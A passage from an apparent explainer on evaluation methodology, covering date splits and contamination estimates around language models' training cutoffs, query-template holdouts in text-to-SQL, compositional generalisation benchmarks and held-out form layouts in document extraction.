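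That fits the results for XGBoost and TabR-S, but the yearbook figures support it less firmly than they seem to. The convolutional networks were still the better choice, averaging 79% accuracy on future portraits compared with 62% for the small network. A weak model also has fewer points to lose before it reaches the 50% expected from guessing. The small network started 19 points above that level and lost 37% of its advantage, while the convolutional networks started 43 points above it and lost about 32% of theirs. The convolutional networks' lead disappears only at the longest time gaps, where all models approach guessing.

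The other collections were text. When predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, the models that read words in order did best on data from their own period but declined most, while one that ignores word order declined more slowly. When sorting scientific abstracts into seven subjects, nearly all the models had an AUC between 97% and 98% and lost about 3 points, whatever their design. Holzinger and Colletti warn that they did not match the model families for size, and that smaller versions of a design tended to decline less than larger ones in the portrait task.

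The averaging method adds some uncertainty because it gives models trained on the least data the most weight in the future average. With ten periods, the earliest cutoff supplies nine of the 45 future cells and the ninth cutoff supplies one, while each supplies one cell for its own period. As a result, a design that needs a lot of data will seem to age faster.

Some of the models used encoders, networks that other researchers had already trained on large collections of text or images. The performance of these models declined relatively slowly on portraits and reviews. But all the text models used an encoder called RoBERTa, released in 2019, while the abstracts begin in 2000. A model "trained up to 2005" therefore relied on an encoder trained on text written years later, because the cutoff applied only to the labelled examples. The same problem arises with any language model whose training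 cutoff is later than the test examples.

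## What can a date split show about a language model with a training cutoff?

People who test a large language model usually have no say in its training data. The data is a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, and the developer seldom publishes it. Many developers do publish a training cutoff and say the data contains nothing from after that date. Evaluators therefore split the test items into those published before the cutoff and those published after it.

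The score on items dated after the training cutoff estimates how well the model handles material it has never seen. Evaluators also compare this score with the score on earlier items to look for contamination, which is leakage from test items or their answers appearing in the training data. If the model solves many more of the earlier items, it may have memorised the answers, but the gap could also be because the later items are harder or cover different topics. An outside evaluator cannot train a second model on later data as a control, so they need another comparison.

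### Dated contest problems

Programming contests are a convenient source of test items because the problems stay secret until the contest and solutions appear online soon afterwards. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records the date of each. Its sixth release has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. A model writes a program for each problem, and its score, called pass@1, is the share of generated programs that pass every test. For a model with a cutoff of October 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, this release has about five months of problems from before the cutoff and eighteen months from after it.

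Memorisation can greatly raise scores. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, reanalysed results from Hubble, a set of models whose developers deliberately put benchmark questions and answers into the training text. In the larger model, one copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40 points.

How much a model gains also depends on how good it already is. Suppose it reproduces a memorised solution with probability w, and otherwise solves the problem with its usual probability p. Its success rate becomes

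w + (1 − w)p,

which is a gain of w(1 − p). With w = 0.2, a model that would have solved 30% of the problems gains 14 points, while one that would have solved 90% gains only 2. A strong model can therefore have memorised as much as a weak one and show a much smaller fall at its cutoff.

### Why a fall is ambiguous

Let H be the score a model would get without any leaked answers, and let B be what leakage adds to its score on the earlier items. The evaluator observes only

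score before − score after = (H before − H after) + B.

A 10-point fall in score after the cutoff could come entirely from leakage, entirely from a change in the items, or from any mixture of the two. Adding test items makes the estimate of the fall more precise but doesn't separate the two causes. Zhang and Stadie prove more generally that, without outside information, one cannot determine from the scores how much leakage contributed.

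Zhang and Stadie also show that a model's performance can fall on later questions even when the answers cannot have leaked into its training data. They asked five recent models to forecast events such as elections, using only questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. They scored each model by how much smaller its squared error was than that of a crowd of human forecasters, and four of the five scored 0.044 to 0.061 higher on the earlier half of their questions. They attribute this to a model knowing most about the period just before its cutoff, since that knowledge becomes less useful as events move on. The apparent contamination depended on how long a period the questions covered. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to the same questions from March to July 2026, every difference shrank to 0.017 or less, and none was distinguishable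 from zero.

### Comparing the fall with that of other models

To separate the effect of leakage from that of a change in the problems, an evaluator needs to estimate how the score would have changed without leakage. Zhang and Stadie estimate this from models trained later, using difference-in-differences, a method common in economics. A comparison model whose cutoff comes after all the problems could have memorised problems from both sides of the target model's cutoff, so any drop in its score at that date should mostly reflect a change in the problems.

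For example, suppose the target model solves 60% of the problems from the five months before its cutoff and 42% of those from the five months after. Models trained later solve 75% and 66% of the same problems. The estimate is

(60 − 42) − (75 − 66) = 9 percentage points.

The evaluator then repeats the calculation at placebo dates, when nothing happened to the target's training data. Suppose that eight months later the target falls from 41% to 35% and the comparison models fall from 65% to 58%. The result is (41 − 35) − (65 − 58) = −1, which is close to zero, as it should be if the 9 points came from the cutoff.

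Zhang and Stadie applied this to LiveCodeBench, using problems from 160 days on either side of each date. They used published results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and generated one program per problem for four newer models.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Estimate at the cutoff, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | +9.0 | excludes zero |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | +9.5 | excludes zero |
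| GPT-5-Mini | May 2024 | +0.5 | −5.8 to +7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | July 2024 | +5.1 | −1.3 to +11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | −18.5 to −5.1 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | December 2024 | −0.2 | −7.8 to +7.5 |

Only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a detectable effect. At five placebo dates, GPT-4o's estimates ranged from −5.6 to −0.6. Claude's highest estimate was +12.8, at December 2024, but the problems end soon after that date and the interval is about five times as wide as the others. Its next highest was +6.9, at May 2024. That is a month after Claude's real cutoff, so this estimate uses mostly the same problems as the one at the real cutoff.

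The results for the newer models are harder to interpret. DeepSeek's estimates were larger at placebo dates in April and May 2024 than at its own cutoff, which could mean that its training data included many solutions from that spring but few from just before July. Memorised answers that helped GPT-5 can't explain its large negative estimate. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the comparison models' scores did not change in the way GPT-5's would have without leakage, so the method fails for GPT-5. For the other models, the intervals are wide enough to include a leakage effect of several points.

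Comparison models are generally hard to choose because a change in the problems has to shift their scores by the same number of points as the target's, even if they are much better or worse than the target overall. In a related test on forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie replaced a well-matched comparison model with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the estimate for Qwen3.5, the model under test, rose from 0.020 to 0.055. The comparison model's cutoff must also be correct. Zhang and Stadie used DeepSeek-R1 as a comparison model for LiveCodeBench and describe it as trained after the last problem, but *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) puts its cutoff at October 2023. If that date is correct, DeepSeek-R1's score may also have fallen at GPT-4o's cutoff, and the 9.0 points would be an underestimate.

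Even a sound estimate describes only the change at the cutoff. Subtracting 9 points from GPT-4o's score on all older problems would be wrong, since the model may have memorised a larger or smaller share of them than of problems from just before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested how such estimates relate to the true benefit of seeing the outcomes. They trained two copies of a model on text that included invented news reports about forecasting questions, and the text differed only in that the first copy's reports stated the outcomes. The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 for the first copy, but seeing the outcomes had improved its forecasts by only 0.024 per question. Most of the stated outcomes were "no", and part of the excess probably arose because the model became more inclined to answer "no" to later questions too, where that answer was more often wrong.

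Among newer models, GPT-5.5 showed the clearest sign of leakage, again on forecasting questions. Zhang and Stadie compared its forecasts with those that two older OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known, so the older forecasts contained no leaked answers. GPT-5.5's advantage over them dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, and jumps of up to 0.048 appeared at dates with no cutoff. A comparison with two models trained only a month later gave a drop of 0.034, which was not distinguishable from zero. Those models may have memorised many of the same outcomes, which would hide part of GPT-5.5's leakage.

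### Results that seem to conflict

*Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's scores in four programming languages on 721 LeetCode problems from 2021 to 2025, grouped by date into six periods. After the cutoff, the model's Java score dropped from 52.0% to 32.8% and its Scala score from 35.8% to 21.6%, while its Haskell and OCaml scores stayed roughly flat. Both Scala figures are below the model's 38.8% on the whole benchmark, so they must be scores for particular periods, not averages over all the problems before and after the cutoff. If the problems were spread evenly, each period would have about 120, and chance alone could easily move the difference between two periods by 10 points.

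The pattern is still informative, because the problems were the same in all four languages. If later problems had been harder, the scores in Haskell and OCaml should have fallen too. About 21% of GPT-4o's programs in each of those two languages failed to compile, but if the failure rate was the same at every date, it would shrink a fall by only about a fifth. LeetCode offers no starter code for Haskell or OCaml, so fewer solutions in those languages have probably reached the web. This fits Lang and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-4o had seen solutions in Java and Scala, and agrees with the effect Zhang and Stadie found for the same model.

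Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) built *InteractBench*, a benchmark of 322 contest problems in which a program must make queries to obtain hidden information. For six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, they calculated the average score on all problems from a given year onwards, then moved the starting year forward. The averages changed gradually, with no sudden fall.

This method would make even a sudden fall in accuracy look gradual. An example is a model that solves 50% of the problems published up to 2023 but only 30% of the later ones, on a benchmark with equally many problems from each year from 2019 to 2025.

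| Problems from this year onwards | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 44.3% | 43.3% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 30.0% |

The 20-point drop between 2023 and 2024 looks like a gradual decline, because every average that starts earlier also includes the later years with low scores. Li and colleagues also used the same calendar years for all the models instead of splitting the problems at each model's cutoff. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether any of the models had memorised solutions.

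*Test of Time* shows that the wording of a question can determine whether a model's performance appears to fall after its training cutoff. Zhang and colleagues used 400 LiveCodeBench problems on which earlier work had found a clear fall for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They had another model, o4-mini, rewrite each problem so that the original solution still worked. The fall was no longer clear on the rewritten problems.

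Rewriting the text removed the difference in performance between old and later problems, which may support the evidence of contamination in GPT-4o. A model that recognises a problem by its wording would lose its advantage on old problems once the wording changed. If the later problems had needed harder algorithms, the difference should have remained. But the rewriting could also have made some problems easier and others harder, so the experiment doesn't settle the cause.

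Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast with scientific papers. They had o4-mini write 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models did no worse on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs, and scored 2.2 points higher on average. When the researchers instead removed words from the papers' abstracts and asked models to fill the gaps, scores mostly fell after the cutoffs. On one set of papers, they fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points, as judged by a language model. On another, they fell by only 0.7 to 2.3 points, and one of the other scoring methods showed a small rise for one model.

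### Why a missing fall does not prove clean data

The papers could have been in the training data whichever kind of question the researchers asked. Zhang and colleagues checked this directly with OLMo 2, whose training data is public, using 40 papers that the data contained. For each question, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answer. The source paper came first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-gap questions and 17.5% of the reasoning questions based on the same papers. The sample is small, but the result shows that a model can have been trained on a document without visibly relying on it to answer a differently worded question. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that finding no fall does not rule out contamination.

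For some purposes that doesn't matter. If rewriting stops a model from using what it memorised, its score on the rewritten questions may be fair even though its training data contained the originals. But a score that stays flat across the cutoff does not prove that the rewriting worked either. In the equation above, the difference is zero if leakage adds 5 points on the earlier items and the later items are 5 points easier. Zhang and colleagues suggest easier questions from recent papers as a possible reason why scores rose after the cutoffs.

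The delay before solutions spread can also hide leakage. If a problem is published a week before the cutoff, its solutions may not have spread far enough to enter the training data. The model then has few memorised answers from the last weeks before its cutoff, so its score declines gradually instead of dropping at one date.

### The supply of fresh questions in late 2026

Researchers still use LiveCodeBench's sixth release, although its newest problems date from April 2025. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, uses it, and *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026), from November, tests on 131 of its problems from February to April 2025. Because the release's problems predate the stated training cutoffs of GPT-5.4 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (December 2025), they cannot serve as an unseen test for those models, though they can be used to compare methods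 on one older model.

Other benchmarks add newer items. LiveBench, which covers mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, was designed to replace about a sixth of its questions every month, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record performance. Li and colleagues plan to refresh InteractBench twice a year. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) says that LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder collection of contest problems, is updated daily. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) used LiveCodeBench Pro contests held after every model's training cutoff. Some techniques for improving the quality of generated code had lowered correctness by up to 9.9 points on HumanEval+, an older benchmark that the models had probably seen. On the new contests, no technique produced a change that Kadam could distinguish from chance.

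Later training cutoffs leave fewer test items dated after them. MiniMax-M3 has a stated cutoff of January 2026, which left Zhang and Stadie with five months of usable forecasting questions. An evaluator working in December 2026 would have about as many months of new problems for a model with a mid-2026 cutoff. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used 167 LiveCodeBench Pro problems from one three-month period in 2025. At a score near 50%, the 95% interval for 167 problems extends almost 8 points in each direction, so a single quarter has too few problems to detect a small change in ability.

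The cutoff may be vague or disputed. *Test of Time* gives August 2024 for Llama 4 Scout, while *AlgoSkill* (2026), a study of algorithm design, gives about November 2024. The two papers therefore disagree on whether the model could have memorised problems from September and October 2024. For Qwen3.5, Zhang and Stadie found only a year, 2026. If a developer states no date, an evaluator can use the model's release date as a safe limit, but this discards items that the model never saw.

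A cutoff can also refer only to the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from general text. Developers then train it further on chosen examples and automatically scored tasks, which may be newer. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes removing the planned test problems from both kinds of later training data. That protects the paper's own test, but an evaluator using other recent problems would need to know what the later stages contained.

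Forecasting questions avoid much of this uncertainty if the model answers before the event. ForecastBench, the source of Zhang and Stadie's questions, keeps forecasts that models submitted before the outcomes were known, so those models cannot have read the results, even if their stated cutoffs are wrong. But the evaluator has to wait for the events to happen, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one being tested.

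## What does holding out query templates test?

Holding out query templates tests whether a model can produce a form of answer it has not seen in training. Holding out dates does not necessarily test this, because a question newer than all the training data can still call for an answer of a familiar form. Text-to-SQL is the task of translating an everyday question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. It suits template holdouts because researchers can identify the template from the correct query.

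Suppose someone asks a geography database "Which cities are in Alabama?" The correct query is

`SELECT city_name FROM city WHERE state_name = 'alabama'`

It takes the table of cities, keeps the rows for Alabama and returns the names. Replacing the value with a variable gives the template:

`SELECT city_name FROM city WHERE state_name = [state]`

"Name the cities of Ohio" and "What cities does Texas have?" share a query template, a request for the cities in a given state. A template-based holdout keeps both questions in the same set, but a random split will often put one in training and the other in the test set. The model then only has to recognise a known request in new words and fill in the right state.

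### The same questions, split two ways

Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues proposed the idea in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018). They call the usual random split a question split and the template-based holdout a query split. They consider the question split the right test if the data cover everything users will want to know. But a system that has learned to answer "What courses does Professor Smith teach?" and "What courses meet on Fridays?" should also be able to find Professor Smith's Friday courses, and the question split doesn't show whether it can.

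A simple baseline tests how far reusing templates can get. It collects the templates in the training set, picks one for each test question and marks which words of the question fill its slots, so it cannot produce a template that is missing from the training set. The table compares this baseline with several neural networks that write the query piece by piece, including one that can copy words from the question. Each score is the percentage of queries that exactly matched the correct one.

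| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Slot-filling baseline, question split | Copying model, question split | Copying model, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46 | 51 | 32 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57 | 71 | 20 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95 | 100 | 4 |
| Scholar (publications) | 4.2 | 52 | 59 | 5 |
| Academic (publications) | 1.1 | 0 | 81 | 74 |
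| IMDB (films) | 1.5 | 0 | 26 | 9 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 1.2 | 1 | 12 | 4 |

The baseline scores zero on every query split by construction. On the question split, it beats the copying model on Advising and comes within 14 points of it on the next four datasets, so a model can score well on that split without being able to compose a query.

On the Advising query split, 675 of the copying model's 705 outputs repeated some other query from the dataset, apart from the names. On ATIS, the model was right about a third of the time, and 162 of its 236 wrong outputs matched no existing query, so it was at least recombining pieces. Many test questions share a query form, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. With about 22 questions per query, the 705 Advising questions represent only some 30 query forms, and Restaurants has 23 forms in total.

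The choice of split also changed which model scored higher. On GeoQuery's question split, the copying model scored 71% and an earlier system by Iyer and colleagues scored 66%. On the query split, the copying model scored 20% and the earlier system scored 40%.

Academic has a small gap because its 196 questions already use 185 distinct queries, so a random split holds out most templates anyway. Even a slot-filler that always chose the right training template and filled it correctly would have scored only 11% on Academic's question split. Low redundancy doesn't explain why the copying model did so well on both splits, though, since IMDB and Yelp have almost as little redundancy and scores on them are poor. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspect that Academic's questions are more regular. Each begins "return me", names the field wanted and then adds any conditions.

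The effect was also limited when the researchers used versions of ATIS and GeoQuery annotated in logical form, a notation that follows the wording of the question more closely than SQL does. "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have the same SQL query but different logical forms. The researchers think models learn more about combining parts from a notation this close to the wording. The test may also simply be easier, because if two wordings of one request count as different templates, holding out one can leave the other in training.

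### What counts as the same template

The result therefore depends on what the template leaves out. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues masked only values, such as the name of a state. Under that rule, the query for Alabama's cities and the following query for Florida's rivers have different templates:

`SELECT river_name FROM river WHERE traverse = 'florida'`

If the table and column names are masked too, both become "select a field from a table where a field equals a value". GeoQuery has 246 distinct queries under the first rule and 98 under the second. For WikiSQL, a large collection of automatically generated questions about Wikipedia tables, the number falls from 77,840 to 488, and one pattern covers more than half of the queries.

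Masking only values produces a test set in which some queries have a new structure and others have a familiar structure with different columns, perhaps columns that never occur in training. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, also masked table and column names so that the test set would contain only new structures. *Do LLMs Align with My Task?* (2025) removes the same names to compare query structure across datasets. A company with one fixed database might prefer to mask only values, because its users would notice if a model applied a familiar structure to the wrong column.

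SQL often allows several ways of writing the same request, so a template can be in the test set while an equivalent one remains in training. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues put each query into a standard style and looked for equivalents by hand. In ATIS alone, they found 141 sets of questions with the same meaning but different SQL, involving 380 queries.

Templates also differ greatly in how often they occur. Li, Mimno and Jo (2026), in *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, collected 20,489 queries for 376 databases, mostly from existing benchmarks. They found 6,699 "hard" templates, which keep the role of each name (table, column or alias), and 4,587 "soft" templates, which replace every name with the same word. Seven soft templates cover 10% of the queries and 605 cover 70%. The rest occur once or a few times each. If developers hold out templates at random, most of the templates in the test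 set will be rare, but a single very common one can dominate the score. Reporting an average over templates alongside the average over questions would reveal this.

### Known parts in new combinations

A new template may combine familiar parts or contain a part absent from the training data. To distinguish these cases, researchers call the smallest units of a query "atoms" and their combinations "compounds". In FunQL, a query language for geography questions, `longest` and `river` are atoms and `longest(river)` is a compound. Compositional generalisation, in the strict sense, means handling new compounds when every atom has appeared in training.

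Compound divergence measures how far the compounds in the two sets differ:

D = 1 − Σ p_k^0.1 · q_k^0.9, summed over all compounds k,

where p_k is the share of compound k in the training set and q_k its share in the test set. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no compound in common. The small exponent on p_k means that it matters far more whether a compound occurs in training than how often. If two compounds make up 90% and 10% of the training set but 10% and 90% of the test set, D is only 0.15. If the training set contains just one of them and the test set contains equal amounts of both, D is 0.46.

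Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, used this measure to build splits for questions written by people. Their algorithm starts from a random split and swaps examples until every atom occurs at least once in training. It then keeps swapping pairs as long as that increases the divergence without removing an atom from training. They call the result a target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) split. To compare it with three other splits, they further trained T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, on each task. The length split puts the longer examples in the test set. Spider is a collection of questions about many databases, and here the same databases appear in both the training and test sets. In the table, "unseen atoms" is the share of test examples that contain an atom absent from training.

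| Split | GeoQuery: accuracy | GeoQuery: compound divergence | GeoQuery: unseen atoms | Spider: accuracy | Spider: compound divergence | Spider: unseen atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.1% | 0.03 | 1.4% | 82.0% | 0.03 | 6.2% |
| Template | 87.0% | 0.07 | 0.9% | 59.2% | 0.08 | 30.3% |
| Length | 39.1% | 0.17 | 4.3% | 49.0% | 0.08 | 27.4% |
| TMCD | 54.3% | 0.19 | 0% | 60.9% | 0.18 | 0% |

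On Spider, the random and template splits have almost exactly the same amount of training data, so training set size can't explain the 23-point fall. On the template split, T5-Base got 53.9% of test examples right when they contained an unseen atom and 61.6% when they didn't, which is still 20 points below the random split. Unseen atoms therefore account for roughly two or three of the 23 points, and the rest comes from new combinations or from other differences between the test sets.

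Compound divergence alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Spider's TMCD split has more than twice the divergence of its template split, yet T5-Base did slightly better on the TMCD split. In 52 of its 201 wrong answers on GeoQuery's TMCD split, the model first went wrong where the correct next symbol had never followed the previous two in training. This suggests that new combinations are hard partly because the model learns which sequences are common in queries as well as what they mean.

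T5-Base lost 4 points on GeoQuery's template split, while the 2018 copying model lost 51. Pre-training on large amounts of text probably helped, but the two tests also differed. Shaw and colleagues used FunQL, which is more compact than SQL, and replaced place names with placeholders beforehand.

### SCAN, COGS and CFQ

Three datasets for studying compositional generalisation use artificial language, which allows exact control over what is new. SCAN pairs commands with actions, so that "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. One of its splits tests on longer sequences than in training, and another tests a known command, such as "turn left", in new combinations. COGS pairs sentences with formal representations of their meaning. CFQ pairs questions with queries in SPARQL, a language for querying databases of linked facts. Its splits maximise compound divergence while keeping the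 atoms similar.

*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that in early tests on COGS, neural networks of the type behind today's language models scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16–35% on new ones. *CompoST* (2025) reports that in early tests on CFQ, accuracy also fell sharply on structurally new combinations.

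Fu and Liu (2026) tested two newer language models in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate each correct output one token at a time, with a method that trains a fine-tuned model further by rewarding it only when the whole output is right. The table shows exact-match accuracy in per cent.

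| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Qwen-2.5-7B, rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, template | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

COGS and CFQ have become much easier, but both models still fail on longer SCAN sequences. When the fine-tuned models got a new combination wrong, they often reproduced a structure from training, as the copying model had done on Advising. Rewarding whole outputs made this less common, but the gains outside the length split are small. Both are small models from 2024, so their scores can't be used to predict how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

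Template splits of the same dataset can differ. In the GeoQuery row, both models scored lower on a template split than the much smaller T5-Base did in Shaw and colleagues' test. These scores can't be compared directly, because Shaw and colleagues made their own split and removed the place names.

Special-purpose systems can solve SCAN almost completely. One, MIRAGE, reached 99.6%, according to *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), but it needs a specification of the grammar. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) cautions that methods with near-perfect scores on these datasets rely on extra training data or on designs that nobody has shown to work at scale elsewhere. For example, Shaw and colleagues' grammar-based parser scored 100% on every SCAN split they tried but produced an output for only about 1% of Spider's questions. They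 also found that models' ranking on SCAN was a poor predictor of their ranking on GeoQuery.

Holding out a template removes it from a large language model's fine-tuning data or from the examples in its prompt, but the pre-training text almost certainly contained many SQL queries of the same form. Somov and Tutubalina tested several models on a cleaned version of Spider. A system based on GPT-4 answered 86% of questions with held-out templates correctly, compared with 67–74% for fine-tuned T5 and Llama 3 models. Spider has been public since 2018, so GPT-4 may also have seen its questions. On the split with longer queries, the GPT-4 system fell to 66% and the others to 24–36%. Somov and Tutubalina report no random-split score for the same data, so the gap between random-split and held-out-template scores is unknown.

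### Right answers from unfamiliar queries

Somov and Tutubalina measured execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same result as the correct query. A template effect can appear larger or smaller under this measure than under exact match.

Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries*, held out each of the ten most frequent templates in a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, one at a time. Their baseline's exact-match accuracy was 37.8% on ordinary splits, which kept whole tables together, and averaged 15.5% on the held-out templates. Its execution accuracy fell much less, from 56.9% to 44.8%. One likely reason is that a model can often get the same answer with a different query. To find the highest value in a column, a query can ask for the maximum, or sort the column and take the first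 row. If only one form is held out, the model can use the other. Wrong queries also return right answers by accident, especially when the correct result is empty. Somov and Tutubalina chose the cleaned version of Spider because it reduces empty results from 1,665 to 231.

In *FRASE* (Diallo and Zouaq, 2025), a model tested on new templates scored lower on text overlap but higher on the answers its queries returned. The data were 30,225 questions about Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, with their SPARQL queries, all drawn from 30 templates. In the original split, every template occurs in both training and test, while in the other, six templates occur only in the test set. Diallo and Zouaq fine-tuned Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, on each split. When the templates were new, its BLEU score, which measures text overlap with the correct query, fell from 86 to 73,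 but execution accuracy rose from 37% to 41%, and F1 on the returned answers rose from 46 to 50.

The paper attributes this to query length. Queries averaged 16 words in the training set and 36 in the test set with new templates, so the model wrote queries that were too short. This lowered BLEU, but short queries contain fewer errors and so run more often. This explanation is possible, but a query that leaves out a condition will often return the wrong answer even if it runs. The six held-out templates may also have been easier to answer correctly. The rise doesn't show that new templates are harmless without a comparison to a model trained on those six templates and tested on the same questions.

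New wording lowered performance more than new templates did. When Diallo and Zouaq tested Phi-4 on questions that people had rephrased, its F1 fell from 46 to 27. The original questions were generated from patterns, so a random split of them tests little variation in language.

They also tried adding a description of each question's meaning to the input, based on frames, which are standard descriptions of situations and the roles in them. This raised execution accuracy on new templates from 41% to 52%. However, they chose the frames for both training and test questions by looking up the relations in the correct SPARQL query, so the model received information that a user's question would not supply. This leakage could account for some or all of the gain, even though the templates were properly held out.

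### When most queries have a precedent

In many organisations, people repeatedly ask for the same kinds of information. Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi (2025), in *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions*, examined the questions that executives at a large bank had sent to its database staff. To get each query's template, they masked only its values. About 30% of the queries had a template that occurred once, and 22% had one that occurred twice. They estimate that if the queries arrived one after another, more than half would share a template with an earlier one.

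Their system, TeCoD, uses this. It compares each new question with stored questions whose queries an expert has checked. If it finds a match, it forces the language model to follow the stored template and fill in only the values. Otherwise, the model writes the query freely, with similar examples in its prompt. This is close to the 2018 slot-filling baseline, with an added fallback for new templates.

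Jivani and colleagues tested TeCoD on BIRD, a harder benchmark than Spider, after generating a stored query with the same template for half of the questions. On those questions, execution accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 73.9% with examples in the prompt to 89.2% with TeCoD. On questions with no stored template, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points across the models tested, because TeCoD sometimes forced a wrong template on them. One recent SQL-specialised model, XiYanSQL QwenCoder-14B, did slightly better on the matched questions when the researchers only instructed it to follow the template (90.4%) than it did with TeCoD (88.1%).

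A strict template-based holdout would show only the loss. For an organisation whose queries recur, the relevant estimate is

expected accuracy = s × (accuracy on known templates) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on new templates),

where s is the share of queries with a known template. With a gain of 15.3 points on known templates and a loss of 7 on new ones, TeCoD pays off once s exceeds 7 / (15.3 + 7), or about 31%. The bank's share is above that, although the gain and the loss come from a benchmark and might be different on the bank's own questions.

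Benchmarks are an unreliable guide to s. Jivani and colleagues found recurring templates for 134 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set, but for 966 of the 1,034 in Spider's. In *TrustSQL*, Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024) deliberately set the mix of seen and unseen query structures. In three of their four datasets, about three quarters of the structures in the test set also occur in training. Scoring seen and unseen structures separately would let each organisation apply its own value of s.

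## What does holding out page layouts and text-generating patterns test?

"Template" can also mean the layout of a form or the pattern used to generate many similar texts. A layout or text pattern fixes part of the input, whereas a query template fixes the shape of the answer. If a model learns to copy the registrant's name from scanned forms that all have the name in the same box, it can learn to copy whatever is in that box, without using the caption or recognising a name. A model trained on generated text can similarly rely on fixed phrases. Holding out the layout or pattern tests whether the model can still do the task without those regularities.

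### Familiar and unfamiliar forms

*VRDU* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) builds a benchmark from two collections of public documents. The first has 1,915 forms, in three layouts, that foreign agents filed with the US government. The model must extract six fields, such as the registrant's name and the filing date. The second has 641 invoices and receipts, in many layouts, for political advertising on television. The model must extract nine fields, such as the advertiser and the total price, as well as every line in the list of broadcasts.

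They defined three settings:

- single template: all training and test forms have the same layout;
- mixed templates: training and test forms come at random from the same set of layouts;
- unseen templates: the test forms have layouts that never occur in training.

The mixed setting is a random split of whole forms. Each form is a document and goes into only one set, so the mixed setting already tests models on held-out documents, and the unseen setting adds only the change of layout.

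Wang and colleagues tested four models. LayoutLM is a language model that takes in each word with its coordinates on the page. LayoutLMv2 adds the page image and the distances between words, LayoutLMv3 makes further use of the image, and FormNet links neighbouring words in a graph. The table gives micro-F1, which is F1 computed on the pooled fields of all forms. Each score is an average over three training sets of 200 forms each, with 300 test forms.

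| Model | Registration, single | Registration, mixed | Registration, unseen | Advertising, mixed | Advertising, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLM | 90.5 | 87.9 | 70.5 | 44.7 | 44.2 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 72.0 | 46.5 | 46.3 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 90.9 | 89.8 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 44.4 |
| FormNet | 92.1 | 90.5 | 77.3 | 43.2 | 42.9 |

On registration forms, scores are lower on unseen templates than on mixed ones, by 13 points for FormNet and up to 27 for LayoutLMv3. The paper's discussion gives a range of 13 to 17, which fits the other three models but leaves out LayoutLMv3. LayoutLMv3 ranks second in the mixed setting, less than a point behind FormNet, but last on the unseen layout, almost 15 points behind it.

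Training on more forms in familiar layouts also raised scores on the unfamiliar one. FormNet's score on the unseen layout rose from 50.5 with 10 training forms to 77.3 with 200, so some of what a model learns from two layouts carries over to a third. LayoutLMv3 scored only 21.2 on the unseen layout after training on 10 forms.

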